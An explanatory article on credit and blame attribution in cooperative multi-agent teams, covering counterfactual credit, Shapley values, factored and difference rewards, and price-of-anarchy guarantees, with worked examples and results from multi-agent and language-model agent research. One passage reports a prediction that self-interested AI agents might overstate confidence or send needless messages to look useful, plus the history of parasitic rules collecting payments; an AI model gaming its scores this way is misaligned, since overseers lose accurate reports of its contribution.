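# Misaligned credit and blame in teams of cooperating agents: when an attribution rule rewards the wrong behaviour

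## How a team's result becomes credit and blame for its members

When several agents work on one task together, the result is usually a single figure for the whole team, such as a profit or a share of questions answered correctly. An attribution rule turns that figure into a separate score for each agent, giving credit for what the agent added to the result or blame for what it took away. Machine learning researchers call the problem of computing these scores credit assignment, but it is much older than their field. Firms face it when they set pay, and courts face it when they decide who was at fault. *The Credit Assignment Problem*, an essay, also includes voters who judge politicians on their record. It defines credit assignment as the problem of "turning feedback into strategy improvements", and on that definition the purpose of a score is to change what somebody does next.

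### The team objective and the shortfall

An agent is anything whose choices affect the result, such as a person, a robot, or a program that runs on a language model (a system that has learned from large amounts of text to produce more of it). An agent's policy gives the action it will take in each situation it may meet, or the probability of each possible action. The policies of all the agents make up the joint policy, written $\pi$.

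The team objective, $J$, is the quantity that the designer wants the team to maximise. Triantafyllou, Singla and Radanovic give a general definition in *On Blame Attribution for Accountable Multi-Agent Sequential Decision Making* (2021). Their teams act over many steps and earn a reward at each one, and $J$ is the expected total:

$$J(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{\pi}\left[r_1 + \gamma r_2 + \gamma^2 r_3 + \cdots\right]$$

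Here $r_1$ and $r_2$ are the team's rewards at the first and second steps, and so on. $\mathbb{E}_{\pi}$ is the average over everything that may happen when the agents follow $\pi$, and the discount factor $\gamma$, a number below one, makes later rewards count for less. The team is cooperative only in the sense that all agents share one reward function, so no agent's gain within the task is another's loss.

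Cooperative teams still fall short. If $\pi^*$ is the best joint policy available and $\pi^b$ is the one the agents followed, the inefficiency is

$$\Delta = J(\pi^*) - J(\pi^b)$$

and this gap is the total available to be blamed. A blame rule, in the formal sense of Triantafyllou and colleagues, takes a description of the task and the joint policy and returns one number, zero or higher, for each agent. Nothing in that definition forces the numbers to add up to $\Delta$, and several well-known rules hand out more or less than the team lost.

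### Two agents and two sites

A small example can test most of the rules. Two agents each choose one of two sites. Site A is worth 10 and site B is worth 4, and a site counts once however many agents cover it, just as a second survey drone over the same field brings back no new information. The agents choose once, simultaneously, so a policy is a choice of site and $J$ is the total value of the sites that at least one agent covers.

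| Agent 1 | Agent 2 | Sites covered | Team result $J$ | Inefficiency $\Delta$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | A | A only | 10 | 4 |
| A | B | A and B | 14 | 0 |
| B | A | A and B | 14 | 0 |
| B | B | B only | 4 | 10 |

The team's highest possible total is 14, with one agent at each site, and it doesn't matter which agent goes where. The total falls to 10 if both agents go to A and to 4 if both go to B.

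The two-site example belongs to a class of games that Seaton and Brown analyse in *The Price of Anarchy is Fragile in Single-Selection Coverage Games* (2021). Engineers use such games to control groups of machines without a central controller, in applications that range from power generation to swarms of autonomous vehicles. The machines start with no interests of their own. A designer gives each one a scoring function and an algorithm that pursues a high score, hoping that their separate choices will produce a good result for the group. In the two-site game, effort carries no penalty and no agent hides anything, so if the agents end up in a bad row of the table, the scoring rule is the first place to look for the cause.

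### What would have happened otherwise

The table gives a single result for the whole team, so it does not show what either agent contributed. Under most attribution rules, an agent's contribution is calculated counterfactually, by comparing the team's actual result with the result if that agent had acted differently and everyone else had acted the same.

How we define "differently" matters more than one might expect. Suppose both agents have gone to A, and the rule has to score agent 1 while keeping agent 2 at A.

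| What agent 1 might have done instead | Team result in that case | Credit for going to A |
|---|---|---|
| Gone to B | 14 | 10 − 14 = −4 |
| Taken no part | 10 | 10 − 10 = 0 |
| Tossed a fair coin between A and B | 12 on average | 10 − 12 = −2 |

The same choice correctly earns −4, 0 or −2, depending on the comparison. The first figure measures the choice against the best alternative, the second measures whether the team needed the agent, and the third measures the choice against the agent's average conduct. In *From Reasoning to Agentic*, a survey of credit assignment for language models, Zhang (2026) says that different reference actions define different quantities, and that researchers should not combine them into an unspecified number called "credit". The two best-known attribution rules both use such comparisons. Marginal contribution makes one comparison per agent, and the Shapley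 value averages an agent's marginal contribution over every order in which the team could assemble.

A two-by-two table lists the results of the alternative actions, but in a real team someone has to find them. For teams of language-model agents that communicate in writing, Chen, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *The Trace Is the State*, estimate them by rerunning the work. They reset the team to the moment before one message, replace that message with a different one, and let the later agents finish. They repeat this several times for each candidate message and rank the candidates by average final reward. With 4 reruns per candidate, the ranking had a correlation of 0.69 with a reference ranking from 16 reruns. A critic, a separate model that predicts the value of a message without running anything, reached 0.29 from the same data. Two of the 16-rerun reference rankings had a correlation of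 only 0.73 with each other, so 0.69 is close to the ceiling.

The method requires that the written record contain everything that affects what happens next, or that any random part can be drawn again. A team does not meet this condition if its work depends on an outside world that nobody can restore. Chen and colleagues also show that deleting an agent is not a substitute for replacing its message, because deletion changes what every later agent reads. It therefore measures the effect of the agent's presence, not of its particular message. In the two-site table, one method gives 0 and the other gives −2.

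Counterfactual comparison also fits one common idea of responsibility, that people answer for an outcome only if they could have done otherwise. *Responsibility Gap and Diffusion in Sequential Decision-Making Mechanisms* (2025) starts from a real accident in which a driver braked for a yellow light and the lorry behind drove into him. The crash would not have happened if the car had driven on or if the lorry had braked too. Both drivers are therefore responsible under the counterfactual test, and a further rule is needed to divide the blame between them.

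The test can also conflict with ordinary moral judgement. Triantafyllou and colleagues imagine two drivers who collide at a junction. One ran a stop sign but could have done nothing else to avoid the crash. The other broke no rule but would probably have escaped the crash by driving above the speed limit. If only consequences count, the law-abiding driver deserves more of the blame. They accept this drawback because the approach gives clear practical guidance, and they present it as a complement to rule-based blame, not a replacement. In the technical literature on attribution rules, "blame" mostly has this consequence-based sense, so a high score need not mean that the agent broke a rule.

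### Three uses of a score

A score affects an agent's behaviour only if it has consequences. It is commonly used to train the agent, to decide its pay or future work, or to judge its responsibility for a failure.

Training is the most direct of them. In reinforcement learning, an agent tries actions and receives a numerical reward, and the learning algorithm makes the well-rewarded actions more likely. An agent trained on its attribution score therefore tends to learn whatever raises that score, whether or not it helps the team. This doesn't require the agent to understand the rule or want to exploit it.

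There is a strong reason to split up a team's reward, because agents learn very little from a single reward for a long piece of work. Zhang describes language-model agents that work through 10 to more than 100 turns before anyone learns whether the task succeeded. If every turn gets the same score, a wrong step at turn 3 is penalised no more than each of the dozens of correct steps after it. Teams add the question of which agent to credit, and they add an orchestrator, the agent that splits the task and starts and directs the others. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems through Orchestration Traces* (2026) points out that credit in such teams has to pass through roles, messages and the orchestrator's decisions about whether to start another agent. The survey lists eight levels at which a method could assign credit, from the whole team down to the single token (a word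 or piece of a word), and finds little research on the message and orchestrator levels. Similarly, only 4 of the 56 core methods that Zhang counts as published between January 2024 and July 2026 are for several agents.

Finer credit can improve a team's performance. When Chen and colleagues used their rerun scores to train a team of two agents, it scored 8.28 percentage points higher on a set of mathematics problems than a team trained with MAGRPO, the stronger of the rival methods they tried. *Who Gets the Reward & Who Gets the Blame?* (2025) instead turns each agent's Shapley value into its training reward, on the reasoning that this rewards agents for helping the team. That reasoning is plausible, but it needs checking.

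Payment and selection have the same effect, but more slowly. In *Shapley-Coop* (2025), self-interested language-model agents negotiate transfers based on their estimated contributions, so that agents benefit from helping the group. Eslami (2026), in *Dynamic Coalition Formation and Communication Pricing in Skill-Based Agentic AI Systems*, proposes that an agent's predicted Shapley value should set the probability that the system calls on it. An agent with a predicted value of zero has a 50% chance of being called, and a higher value raises that chance. The system then uses the values from finished tasks to correct its predictions for later ones. Eslami also suggests using the same values to divide computing budgets, and to set prices when the agents belong to different companies.

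A company that earns money whenever the system calls on its agent has an interest in that agent's score. Eslami predicts that a self-interested agent might, for example, avoid difficult tasks, overstate its confidence to be chosen, or send needless messages to look useful. Eslami's simulation doesn't test these predictions, because its agents have fixed skills and make no strategic choices.

Something similar did happen in an older case. In the 1970s the computer scientist John Holland began work on learning programs made of many small rules that paid one another for services, and *The Credit Assignment Problem* recounts what went wrong with an early payment scheme. A rule that produced a good output received money and passed some of it back to the rules that had activated it. Parasitic rules appeared, which accumulated money by activating useful rules while contributing nothing themselves.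 These rules were fragments of a program with no capacity for deceit, but they survived because the scheme kept any rule that collected payments.

The third use is to determine which agent caused a failure. *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* (Zhang, Yin and colleagues, 2025) defines this counterfactually. An agent's mistake at some step is a decisive error if correcting it would have turned the failure into a success. If a run contains several decisive errors, the blame goes to the earliest one.

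A verdict on a past failure creates an incentive for people and firms because they anticipate it. Triantafyllou and colleagues tie accountability to facing consequences for one's actions, and they warn that a rule that assigns too little blame encourages bad conduct by lowering the penalty. A language-model agent may keep no memory of the verdict, in which case the verdict affects its conduct through its developers. Zhang and colleagues describe the usual cycle, in which developers test the system, trace the failure to a component and improve that component. Developers therefore rewrite the agents that are blamed and leave the others unchanged. After enough rounds, much of the team's conduct will be the kind that escapes blame, and whether it is also good conduct depends on the rule.

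A score used only for explanation does not change how the agents behave. *Collective eXplainable AI* (2021) uses Shapley values to show human readers how much each agent contributes in simulated cooperative tasks. It reports that the values estimate contributions well, though they cannot explain a single run or justify a particular action. If one of the values were wrong, a reader would have a false belief about the team, but the agents would behave as before because nothing they receive depends on it. This protection ends once someone acts on the explanation. *Who Gets the Reward & Who Gets the Blame?* uses the same formula for training, and *Shapley-Coop* uses it for payment, so whether a score is an incentive depends on how people use it.

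Where scores do act as incentives, game theory offers a way to predict the outcome. A pure Nash equilibrium is a set of definite choices, one per agent, in which no agent can raise its own score by changing only its own choice. Agents that each pursue their own score have no reason to leave an equilibrium once they reach it, so Seaton and Brown judge a scoring rule by how good the team's result is at the equilibria it produces.

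In the two-site game, the designer wants the equilibria to be the two rows worth 14. The table lists only team results, which don't guarantee this because an equilibrium depends on the individual scores. The same two agents can end up in different rows under two rules that both look fair.

### Where the phrase "value misalignment" comes from

The phrase "value misalignment" comes from the abstract of the 2021 paper by Triantafyllou and colleagues, who report that the Shapley value is "not performance-incentivizing" and that the related Banzhaf index may over-blame agents. They introduce a new rule to mitigate "these value misalignment and fairness issues". Misalignment most naturally refers to the first fault and unfairness to the second. On that reading, the phrase describes a scoring rule that works against the team's objective, whereas "value alignment" in writing on AI usually concerns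 the fit between a machine's goals and human values. The body of the paper uses a precise property called performance monotonicity. A rule has this property if an agent never gets more blame for changing its policy when the other agents' policies stay fixed and the team performs at least as well as before.

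## What makes an attribution rule misaligned

Performance monotonicity suggests a test for any attribution rule. The rule is misaligned if, with all other agents' behaviour fixed, one agent can change its own behaviour in a way that improves the team objective $J$ but brings it less credit or more blame, or that worsens $J$ but brings it more credit or less blame.

Credit for own output, a very natural rule, fails the test. It gives each agent the value of its output measured in isolation. In the two-site game, an agent at A gets 10 and an agent at B gets 4, even if the other agent is at the same site. When both are at A, the team's total is 10. If agent 1 then moves to B, the total rises to 14, but agent 1's credit falls from 10 to 4.

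An agent always gets 6 more credit for going to A than for going to B. Both agents therefore go to A, and this only equilibrium gives the team 10 when 14 was available. *Adaptive reinforcement learning of multi-agent ethically-aligned behaviours* (2023) makes the general point that such local rewards encourage greedy behaviour and do not always foster collaboration. However, whether the rule is misaligned depends on the task. Crediting agents for their own output fails here because one agent's choice changes the value of the other's. If a second visit to a site were worth as much as the first, the team's total would be the sum of the two outputs, and the same rule would be perfectly aligned.

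### Two standards of alignment

Triantafyllou and colleagues state performance monotonicity for policies. Let $\pi_i$ and $\pi_i'$ be two policies that agent $i$ might follow, let $\pi_{-i}$ be the policies of everyone else, and let $\beta_i$ and $\beta_i'$ be the blame that agent $i$ gets in each case. The rule is performance-monotonic if, for every task and every choice of these policies,

$$J(\pi_i, \pi_{-i}) \le J(\pi_i', \pi_{-i}) \;\Rightarrow\; \beta_i \ge \beta_i'$$

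If two of an agent's policies lead to the same team performance, the condition applies in both directions, so the agent's blame must also be the same. So when the other agents' policies are fixed, an agent's policy can affect its blame only through the team's performance.

An agent that performs better may not receive less blame, though. Triantafyllou and colleagues point out that a trivial rule that gives every agent zero blame has all the properties on their list except full allocation. Under that rule, an agent gains nothing by either harming or helping the team.

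An older and stricter standard excludes this case. In the 1990s David Wolpert, Kagan Tumer and others at NASA's Ames Research Center studied how to choose rewards for large groups of learning agents that have little or no central control. Wolpert, Wheeler and Tumer (1999), in *Collective Intelligence for Control of Distributed Dynamical Systems*, call a system factored if each agent's reward $g_i$ satisfies

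$$g_i(z_i, z_{-i}) \ge g_i(z_i', z_{-i}) \iff J(z_i, z_{-i}) \ge J(z_i', z_{-i})$$

Here $z_i$ and $z_i'$ are two possible actions for agent $i$, $z_{-i}$ is what the other agents do, and $G$ is the team objective. The condition is an "if and only if", so the agent's reward has to rise whenever $G$ rises. A rule that never assigns blame fails this condition because when agent 1 moves from A to B, $G$ rises by 4 but agent 1's reward stays at 0.

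| Effect of one agent's change on the team result | A rule that is merely not misaligned | Performance monotonicity | Factored reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Better | Score gets no worse | Score gets no worse | Score improves |
| The same | Anything may happen | Score stays the same | Score stays the same |
| Worse | Score gets no better | Score gets no better | Score worsens |

Wolpert and Tumer (1999), in *An Introduction to Collective Intelligence*, proved exactly which rewards are factored. They are the ones of the form

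$$g_i = \Phi_i(z_{-i}, J)$$

where $\Phi_i$ is any function that increases strictly with $J$. One direction of the proof is immediate, since with $z_{-i}$ fixed a higher $J$ gives a higher $g_i$. For the other, take a factored reward and two actions that lead to the same team result. The definition forces the two rewards to be equal, so the agent's own action can matter only through $J$, and a higher $J$ must give a higher reward. The theorem leaves a designer a lot of freedom, because $\Phi_i$ can differ from agent to agent and can depend in any way at all on what the others do.

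Both standards concern one agent's change at a time. A factored reward lets an agent lower its colleagues' scores as long as the team result rises. It also cannot get a team out of a position that only a joint change would improve. For example, suppose two agents can lift a table, and the team gets 10 if both lift, 0 if only one does, and 1 if neither tries. When neither tries, each would make things worse by lifting alone, so they may stay at 1 even if the rule gives each of them the full team result as its score. This is a failure of coordination, and the scores accurately reflect what each agent can achieve alone. The two-site game has no such position, and its only pure equilibria under any factored reward are the two rows worth 14.

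### A wrong objective and an unfair division

An attribution rule is aligned or misaligned relative to a particular $J$. If $J$ is the wrong quantity, agents with factored rewards will pursue it anyway, and a better attribution rule will only make them more effective at doing so. Designers sometimes substitute one objective for another on purpose. In *Improving Search Algorithms by Using Intelligent Coordinates*, Wolpert, Tumer and Bandari wanted agents to pack items into as few bins as possible. To improve performance, they trained the agents on a different formula, which favours bins that are either full or empty, and then judged the results by the number of bins. The substitution worked well there, but the alignment test can't show whether the formula agrees with the bin count, because it only checks the attribution rule against the chosen $J$.

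A rule that pays agent 1 twice the team result and agent 2 a tenth of it is factored for both, though few people would call it fair. A factored rule may also assign credit that adds up to more than the team result. *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* (2026) gives an example with three agents whose joint result is 14. Removing one agent would lower the result by 6, 6 or 3, depending on which one, so their contributions sum to 15. The paper argues that this mismatch matters when agents learn from the figures, because the surplus is spread among them arbitrarily. The mismatch also changes the size of the rewards and is a problem for anyone who has only 14 to pay out, but it gives no agent a reason to act against the team. *Who Deserves the Reward?* (2026), a paper on training teams of language-model agents, likewise lists alignment with the global goal and accurate individual credit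 as separate requirements.

Individual scores that add up exactly to the team objective don't guarantee alignment either. Wolpert and Tumer consider drivers who each care about how quickly they arrive, and define the team objective as the sum of their scores. Any change that benefits every driver therefore raises the total. But each driver decides separately, taking the route or gap that is best for them and delaying everyone behind, which results in rush-hour traffic.

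### Aligned rewards that are hard to learn from

The simplest factored reward gives every agent the whole team result, $g_i = J$. No agent can raise its reward without raising everyone's. (If useful work carried a penalty for the agent doing it, that agent might still prefer to leave it to the others, but in the games here it carries none.) However, the other agents also affect $J$, and in a large team their effects can hide those of any single agent.

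Wolpert and Tumer measure this with learnability. In simplified notation, it is

$$\Lambda_i = \frac{\text{average of } |g_i(z_i', z_{-i}) - g_i(z_i, z_{-i})|}{\text{average of } |g_i(z_i, z_{-i}') - g_i(z_i, z_{-i})|}$$

The numerator is how much the agent's reward typically changes when only that agent acts differently, which is the signal it has to learn from. The denominator is how much the agent's reward typically changes when the others act differently, which is noise for the agent.

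Suppose that 100 agents each add either 1 or 0 to a total, choosing by coin toss. An agent whose reward is the whole total has to learn whether adding 1 is better. Adding 1 instead of 0 raises its reward by 1, but the other 99 agents' combined contribution varies from round to round with a standard deviation of about 5. To estimate the difference with a standard error of 0.5, the agent needs about 200 tries of each action. If its reward were the total minus everyone else's contributions, one try of each would be enough.

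A shared reward can be aligned even if it sometimes reinforces an agent's errors. *GeoDisaster* (2026), which presents a benchmark for teams of agents that analyse disasters, makes the common complaint that one shared final reward also reinforces an agent whose errors its teammates repaired, and calls this "a fundamentally incorrect credit signal". The signal is incorrect in that single run. But suppose the team succeeds 95% of the time when the agent does its step properly and 80% of the time when it makes the error. Over many runs, training then reinforces the proper step more often per attempt than the error, so the agent improves on average. However, it has to learn from a difference of 15 percentage points in the success rate when each run's reward is only 0 or 1.

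In general, no reward is both factored and completely free of noise from the other agents. A reward without that noise can depend only on the agent's own action. In the two-site game, B is better if the partner is at A, and A is better if the partner is at B, so no ranking that ignores the partner can be right in both cases. Credit for own output is free of this noise. After one visit to each site, an agent learns that A yields 10 and B yields 4, and it then settles on A, which lowers the team's total by 4.

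### Difference utilities

A designer can often remove much of the noise without losing alignment, by subtracting something that the agent cannot influence. A difference utility has the form

$$U_i(z) = J(z_i, z_{-i}) - D(z_{-i})$$

where the baseline $D$ depends only on what the others do. The proof that it is factored takes one line. If agent $i$ switches from $z_i$ to $z_i'$ while the others stay put, $D$ is the same before and after, so

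$$U_i(z_i', z_{-i}) - U_i(z_i, z_{-i}) = J(z_i', z_{-i}) - J(z_i, z_{-i})$$

The agent's reward changes by exactly as much as the team result does.

There are two standard choices of $D$. The wonderful life utility subtracts what the team result would have been if the agent had taken some fixed default action, such as staying away. The aristocrat utility subtracts the average team result over all the actions the agent might have taken, weighted by how likely the agent was to take each one. When agent 2 is at A, agent 1's rewards are as follows.

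| Agent 1's choice | Own output | Whole team result | Wonderful life (default: absent) | Aristocrat (average of A and B) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 10 | 10 − 10 = 0 | 10 − 12 = −2 |
| B | 4 | 14 | 14 − 10 = 4 | 14 − 12 = 2 |
| Change from A to B | −6 | +4 | +4 | +4 |

The three factored rewards have different levels but give the move the same value. Tumer and Wolpert report in *Collectives for the Optimal Combination of Imperfect Objects* that, under mild approximations, the aristocrat utility has the highest learnability of any difference utility. The wonderful life utility is usually easier to compute because it needs only one alternative, not an average over all of them.

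How much the subtraction helps depends on how closely the agents' choices interact. In the two-site game it helps very little. If agent 2 picks its site by tossing a coin, the variance this adds to agent 1's reward, averaged over agent 1's two choices, is 14.5 under both the whole-team reward and the wonderful life utility, and 12.25 under the aristocrat utility. Agent 2's choice changes the value of agent 1's options, and no baseline can remove that effect. The subtraction helps far more in large teams where most agents barely affect one another, because nearly all the noise in an agent's reward comes from things that would have happened whatever that agent did.

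### The bar problem

The best-known early test of these ideas uses the economist W. Brian Arthur's puzzle about a bar that people enjoy only when it isn't too crowded. In Wolpert and colleagues' 1999 version, 168 agents each choose one of seven nights every week. A night with $x$ visitors is worth $x e^{-x/6}$ to the team, which is highest when $x$ is 6. There are four times as many agents as the bar can comfortably hold over the week, so the best plan is to put 6 agents on each of six nights and send the other 132 to the seventh, giving up that night's value.

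Each agent kept a running estimate of the reward for each night, and favoured nights with higher estimates. The learning algorithm and its settings were the same throughout, and only the reward varied:

- an equal share of the value of the night the agent attended;
- the value of the whole week, paid in full to everyone;
- the wonderful life reward, which is the value of the week minus its value if that agent had stayed at home.

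The equal shares add up exactly to the team's total, but the agents rewarded with them did worst. In a typical run, the team's total at week 2,000 was 3.25 with equal shares, 6.01 with the whole-team reward and 13.05 with the wonderful life reward. Averaged over 50 runs, agents given equal shares performed worse as they learned.

Under equal shares, an agent on a night with $x$ visitors gets $e^{-x/6}$, which is larger on emptier nights, so the agents spread out evenly and overcrowd all seven nights. If one of the 132 surplus agents in the best plan moves to a night with 6 visitors, its share rises from almost nothing to 0.31, while the team's total falls by about 0.03. Equal shares therefore fail the alignment test. Under the wonderful life reward, the same agent would get about −0.03 for the move, so it would have no reason to make it.

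Agents trained on the whole-team reward eventually reached the best result, but they needed 6,500 weeks, more than 30 times as long as agents with the wonderful life reward. In a variant where only one night had any value, they took 1,250 weeks, 5 times as long as the wonderful life agents. Wolpert and colleagues put the ratio of the two rewards' learnabilities at about 11, although their formula gives about 23 for these settings. In the one-night variant, the whole-team reward worked well for small groups, but performance fell as the researchers added agents.

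Later experiments on other tasks found the same pattern. In one by Tumer and Wolpert, 100 to 1,000 agents each controlled one faulty measuring device and had to choose a set of devices whose errors cancelled out. Within 200 steps, agents on the whole-team reward did worse than a simple search without learning, while agents on the aristocrat utility outperformed that search, by up to a factor of twenty with 1,000 devices. In the bin-packing task of Wolpert and colleagues, agents with the wonderful life utility came within one bin of the best known packing in 72% of runs with 20 items, while agents with the whole-team reward never came that close.

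### When the baseline is wrong

The one-line proof needs a baseline that the agent cannot influence, which is easy to get wrong when agents react to each other. Wolpert and Tumer showed this with a version of the bar problem in which some agents are leaders, and each leader has two followers who must attend on whatever night the leader picks. In a case with two nights, a leader's group earns the team a reward of 1 on night 1 and 0 on night 0, so the leader should pick night 1.

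Suppose the designer overlooks the followers and computes the baseline by moving only the leader to night 0. If the leader picked night 1, the baseline has the leader on night 0 and both followers still on night 1. This can never happen, but the team's formula still gives it a value, say 2. The leader's reward is then 1 − 2 = −1 for night 1 and 0 − 0 = 0 for night 0. This reward is called a wonderful life reward, but it is misaligned because the leader's choice moves the followers and so changes the baseline. When the baseline moves the followers too, the rewards are correctly 1 and 0.

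In simulations with values chosen to make this mistake as harmful as possible, the team started badly and got worse. At week 500 the researchers switched on a procedure that looked for agents with correlated attendance and included them in each other's baselines. Performance then rose quickly to the best possible level.

Teams of language-model agents that work in sequence raise the same difficulty, since each agent reads what earlier ones wrote. Deshmukh, Subramanian and colleagues (2026), in *COSAC*, adapt the aristocrat utility to such teams. Their baseline depends only on the actions of earlier agents, which the current agent cannot change, and the current agent gets credit for how its output changes the work of later agents. They fit a statistical model of the team reward and use it to compute the comparisons, instead of rerunning the task for every alternative.

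In simulated games with 16 agents, where the correct credit could be calculated exactly, the shared team reward had 30 times the mean squared error of the new method's estimates. Better credit made less difference to what the agents learned. The average shortfall from the best possible reward was slightly smaller under the shared reward with two agents (0.116 against 0.125), but larger with ten (0.125 against 0.102). For a planner, an implementer, a reviewer and a finaliser learning to write programs together, the new method cut the shortfall during training by 61%. However, one of the ten programming tasks accounted for most of that gain, and both methods ended at the same final reward in 22 of 30 runs, so the main benefit there was faster learning.

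### Hidden gifts

Agents can also fail to learn a helpful act because they never see what it does. Malenfant and Richards (2025), in *The challenge of hidden gifts in multi-agent reinforcement learning*, study this with two agents on a small grid that holds two locked doors and one key. Each agent has its own door and sees only the nine squares around it. An agent earns 0.5 when it opens its door, and once both doors are open each agent gets another 1. The first agent to open its door should therefore put the key down for the other. The second agent gets no signal that its partner has left the key for it, so the act is a hidden gift. The giver earns nothing from it until the second agent has found and used the key.

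The reward for this act passes the alignment test. An agent whose door is open has no further use for the key, so it loses nothing by dropping it, and if the partner then opens the other door, both get 1 more. Even so, Malenfant and Richards found that agents trained with any of the nine learning algorithms they tried opened both doors less often than agents that acted at random. With four of the algorithms, the agents stopped dropping the key altogether. With some of the others, they learned to open their own door for the quick reward and then mostly kept the key.

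The researchers then gave the agents more information. Telling each agent whether its door was open and whether it held the key did not help. Showing each agent its own last action helped, but only with a standard policy gradient, the simplest method tested, which makes an action more likely when the rewards that follow it are higher than expected. Because these agents had some memory, they could now connect a late reward with their own earlier decision to drop the key. Three more complex methods still failed with the same information, including one designed to give each agent counterfactual credit.

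Malenfant and Richards suspect that methods in which agents share an estimate of future reward failed because noise from one agent obscures the learning signal for another. They have not fully explained why another popular family of methods also failed. Even the successful agents were erratic, because the value of dropping the key depends on a partner that is still learning. In the version published in 2026, Malenfant and Richards add a correction for this to each agent's learning rule, and the agents then cooperate more consistently.

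The grid is tiny and the agents can't talk, and Malenfant and Richards note that communication might make the problem easier. But a designer who saw only that an agent keeps a key it no longer needs could easily conclude that the reward favours selfishness. Changing the reward for that reason wouldn't fix the real obstacle, which is that the agent has no record of what it did.

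## The Shapley value: shares that add up and still reward the wrong choice

A difference utility follows the team objective, but the agents' scores need not add up to the team's result, which is a problem for anyone dividing a fixed sum, such as a firm sharing out a bonus. Shapley values, which Lloyd Shapley introduced in 1953, always add up to the team's result. *Shapley-Coop* and Eslami's selection scheme both rely on them.

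### An average over every order of arrival

Imagine that the agents join the team one at a time, and that each gets credit for the amount by which the team's result rises when it joins. The credit then depends on the order, because an agent that joins late may find its work already done. The Shapley value is the average of this credit over all possible orders:

$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \not\ni i} \frac{1}{n\binom{n-1}{|S|}}\,\Big[v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)\Big]$$

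The sum covers every group $S$ that agent $i$ could join, from the empty group to all $n-1$ other agents, and $v(S)$ is the result $S$ would produce by itself. The difference in brackets is agent $i$'s marginal contribution to that group. The fraction is the proportion of orders in which exactly the members of $S$ join before agent $i$. Agent $i$ is equally likely to take any of the $n$ places, and the $\binom{n-1}{|S|}$ groups of size $|S|$ that could come before it are equally likely.

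Two agents can join in only two orders, so if an empty team produces nothing, the formula shrinks to

$$\phi_1 = \tfrac12\, v(\{1\}) + \tfrac12\,\Big[v(\{1,2\}) - v(\{2\})\Big]$$

Suppose agent 1 would produce 6 alone, agent 2 would produce 2 alone, and together they produce 12. Agent 1 adds 6 if it joins first and 10 if it joins second, so its share is the average, 8. Agent 2 adds 2 or 6, so its share is 4. Each gets what it would have produced alone plus half of the extra 4. An exact calculation for ten agents requires results for 1,024 groups, including the empty one, so researchers often estimate the value for larger teams from a random sample of joining orders.

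The usual argument for the Shapley value is that no other rule has all four of these properties:

- the scores sum exactly to the team's result (full allocation);
- two agents that add the same amount to every group get the same score (symmetry);
- an agent that adds nothing to any group gets nothing;
- if the team does two separate tasks, an agent's score for both is the sum of its scores for each.

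In 1985 the economist H. Peyton Young proved that fewer conditions are enough to single out the Shapley value. It is the only rule that meets three conditions, each hard to object to: the scores add up to the team's total (full allocation), agents that contribute identically get equal scores (symmetry), and each agent's score depends only on its own marginal contributions.

Young's result implies that if an agent's marginal contributions to all groups rise, its score rises too. The incentive this creates is limited, because a useful change of behaviour often raises some of an agent's contributions and lowers others, and then the guarantee doesn't apply. The axioms cover how to divide a result once the values $v(S)$ are known. They don't cover how an agent will respond to being scored, although its choices help determine those values.

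### Both agents go to the better site

In the two-site game, $v(S)$ is the total value of the sites that the members of $S$ have chosen. If both agents are at A, each adds 10 when counted first and 0 when counted second, so each scores the average, 5. If agent 1 moves to B, it adds 4 in either order, so its score is 4.

| Agent 1 | Agent 2 | Agent 1's score | Agent 2's score | Team result $J$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
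| A | A | 5 | 5 | 10 |
| A | B | 10 | 4 | 14 |
| B | A | 4 | 10 | 14 |
| B | B | 2 | 2 | 4 |

Agent 1 therefore loses 1 by making a move that raises the team's result by 4. If agent 2 is at B instead, agent 1 gets 10 at A and 2 at B. So each agent does better at A whatever the other does. The only pure equilibrium has both agents at A, where the team gets 10 of a possible 14.

The two-agent formula shows where the fault lies. With agent 2's choice fixed, $v(\{2\})$ is also fixed, so any change that agent 1 makes alters its score by

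$$\Delta\phi_1 = \tfrac12\,\Delta v(\{1\}) + \tfrac12\,\Delta J$$

Half of agent 1's score follows the team objective $J$. The other half follows what agent 1 would have produced alone, which in this game is the same as credit for its own output, and that rule also leads both agents to choose A. If agent 1 moves to B, $J$ rises by 4 but its solo result falls by 6, so its score falls by half the difference, which is 1. The problem can get worse in larger teams, because in a team of $n$ agents the full team's result has a weight of only $1/n$ in each score. In a team of ten, the other nine tenths depend on what the agent would have added to smaller teams that never did the work.

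With A worth 10, the agents crowd together under this rule only when B is worth less than 5. If B were worth 6, an agent sharing A would gain 1 by moving to B, and the agents would spread out as they should. Triantafyllou and colleagues found the corresponding fault in blame attribution, where an agent's Shapley blame score can rise after it improves the team's performance.

### The worst case over many games

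The price of anarchy measures how badly a rule can perform across a whole class of games, rather than in one bad example. Paccagnan, Chandan and Marden (2018), in *Utility Design for Distributed Resource Allocation*, define it for a single game as the team's result at its worst pure equilibrium divided by the best possible result. For a class of games, it is the lowest such ratio of any game in the class. Despite the name, a higher figure is better. The two-site game under the Shapley value has a price of anarchy of 10/14, or about 71%.

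The two-site game is a small case of a coverage game, which can have many agents and sites. Each agent may have its own options and may cover several sites. In these games the Shapley value divides each site's value equally among the agents covering it, because the first agent to reach a site adds the site's whole value, and each of the $k$ agents there comes first in $1/k$ of the orders.

In the second part of the same work, Paccagnan and Marden (2018) derive an exact formula for the price of anarchy of any rule in which an agent's credit at a site depends only on the site's value and the number of agents there. It gives these guarantees:

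| Largest number of agents | Equal share (Shapley value) | Best rule of this kind |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 66.7% | 66.7% |
| 3 | 60.0% | 63.6% |
| 10 | 52.6% | 63.2% |
| No limit | 50.0% | 63.2% |

The last figure in the table is $1 - 1/e$. In the worst two-agent case, B is worth exactly half as much as A. If A is worth 10 and B is worth 5, two agents at A get 5 each and neither gains by moving to B, so the team can stay at 10 when 15 was available.

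When two agents choose the same site, the best rule for large teams gives each about 42% of the site's value. When three do, each gets about 25%. Equal shares would give them 50% and 33%. The smaller shares make crowded sites less attractive, but they leave part of the credit unassigned. Paccagnan and Marden note that equal share is the only rule of this kind whose scores always sum to the team's result, so a designer who wants the stronger guarantee has to accept scores that don't always do so.

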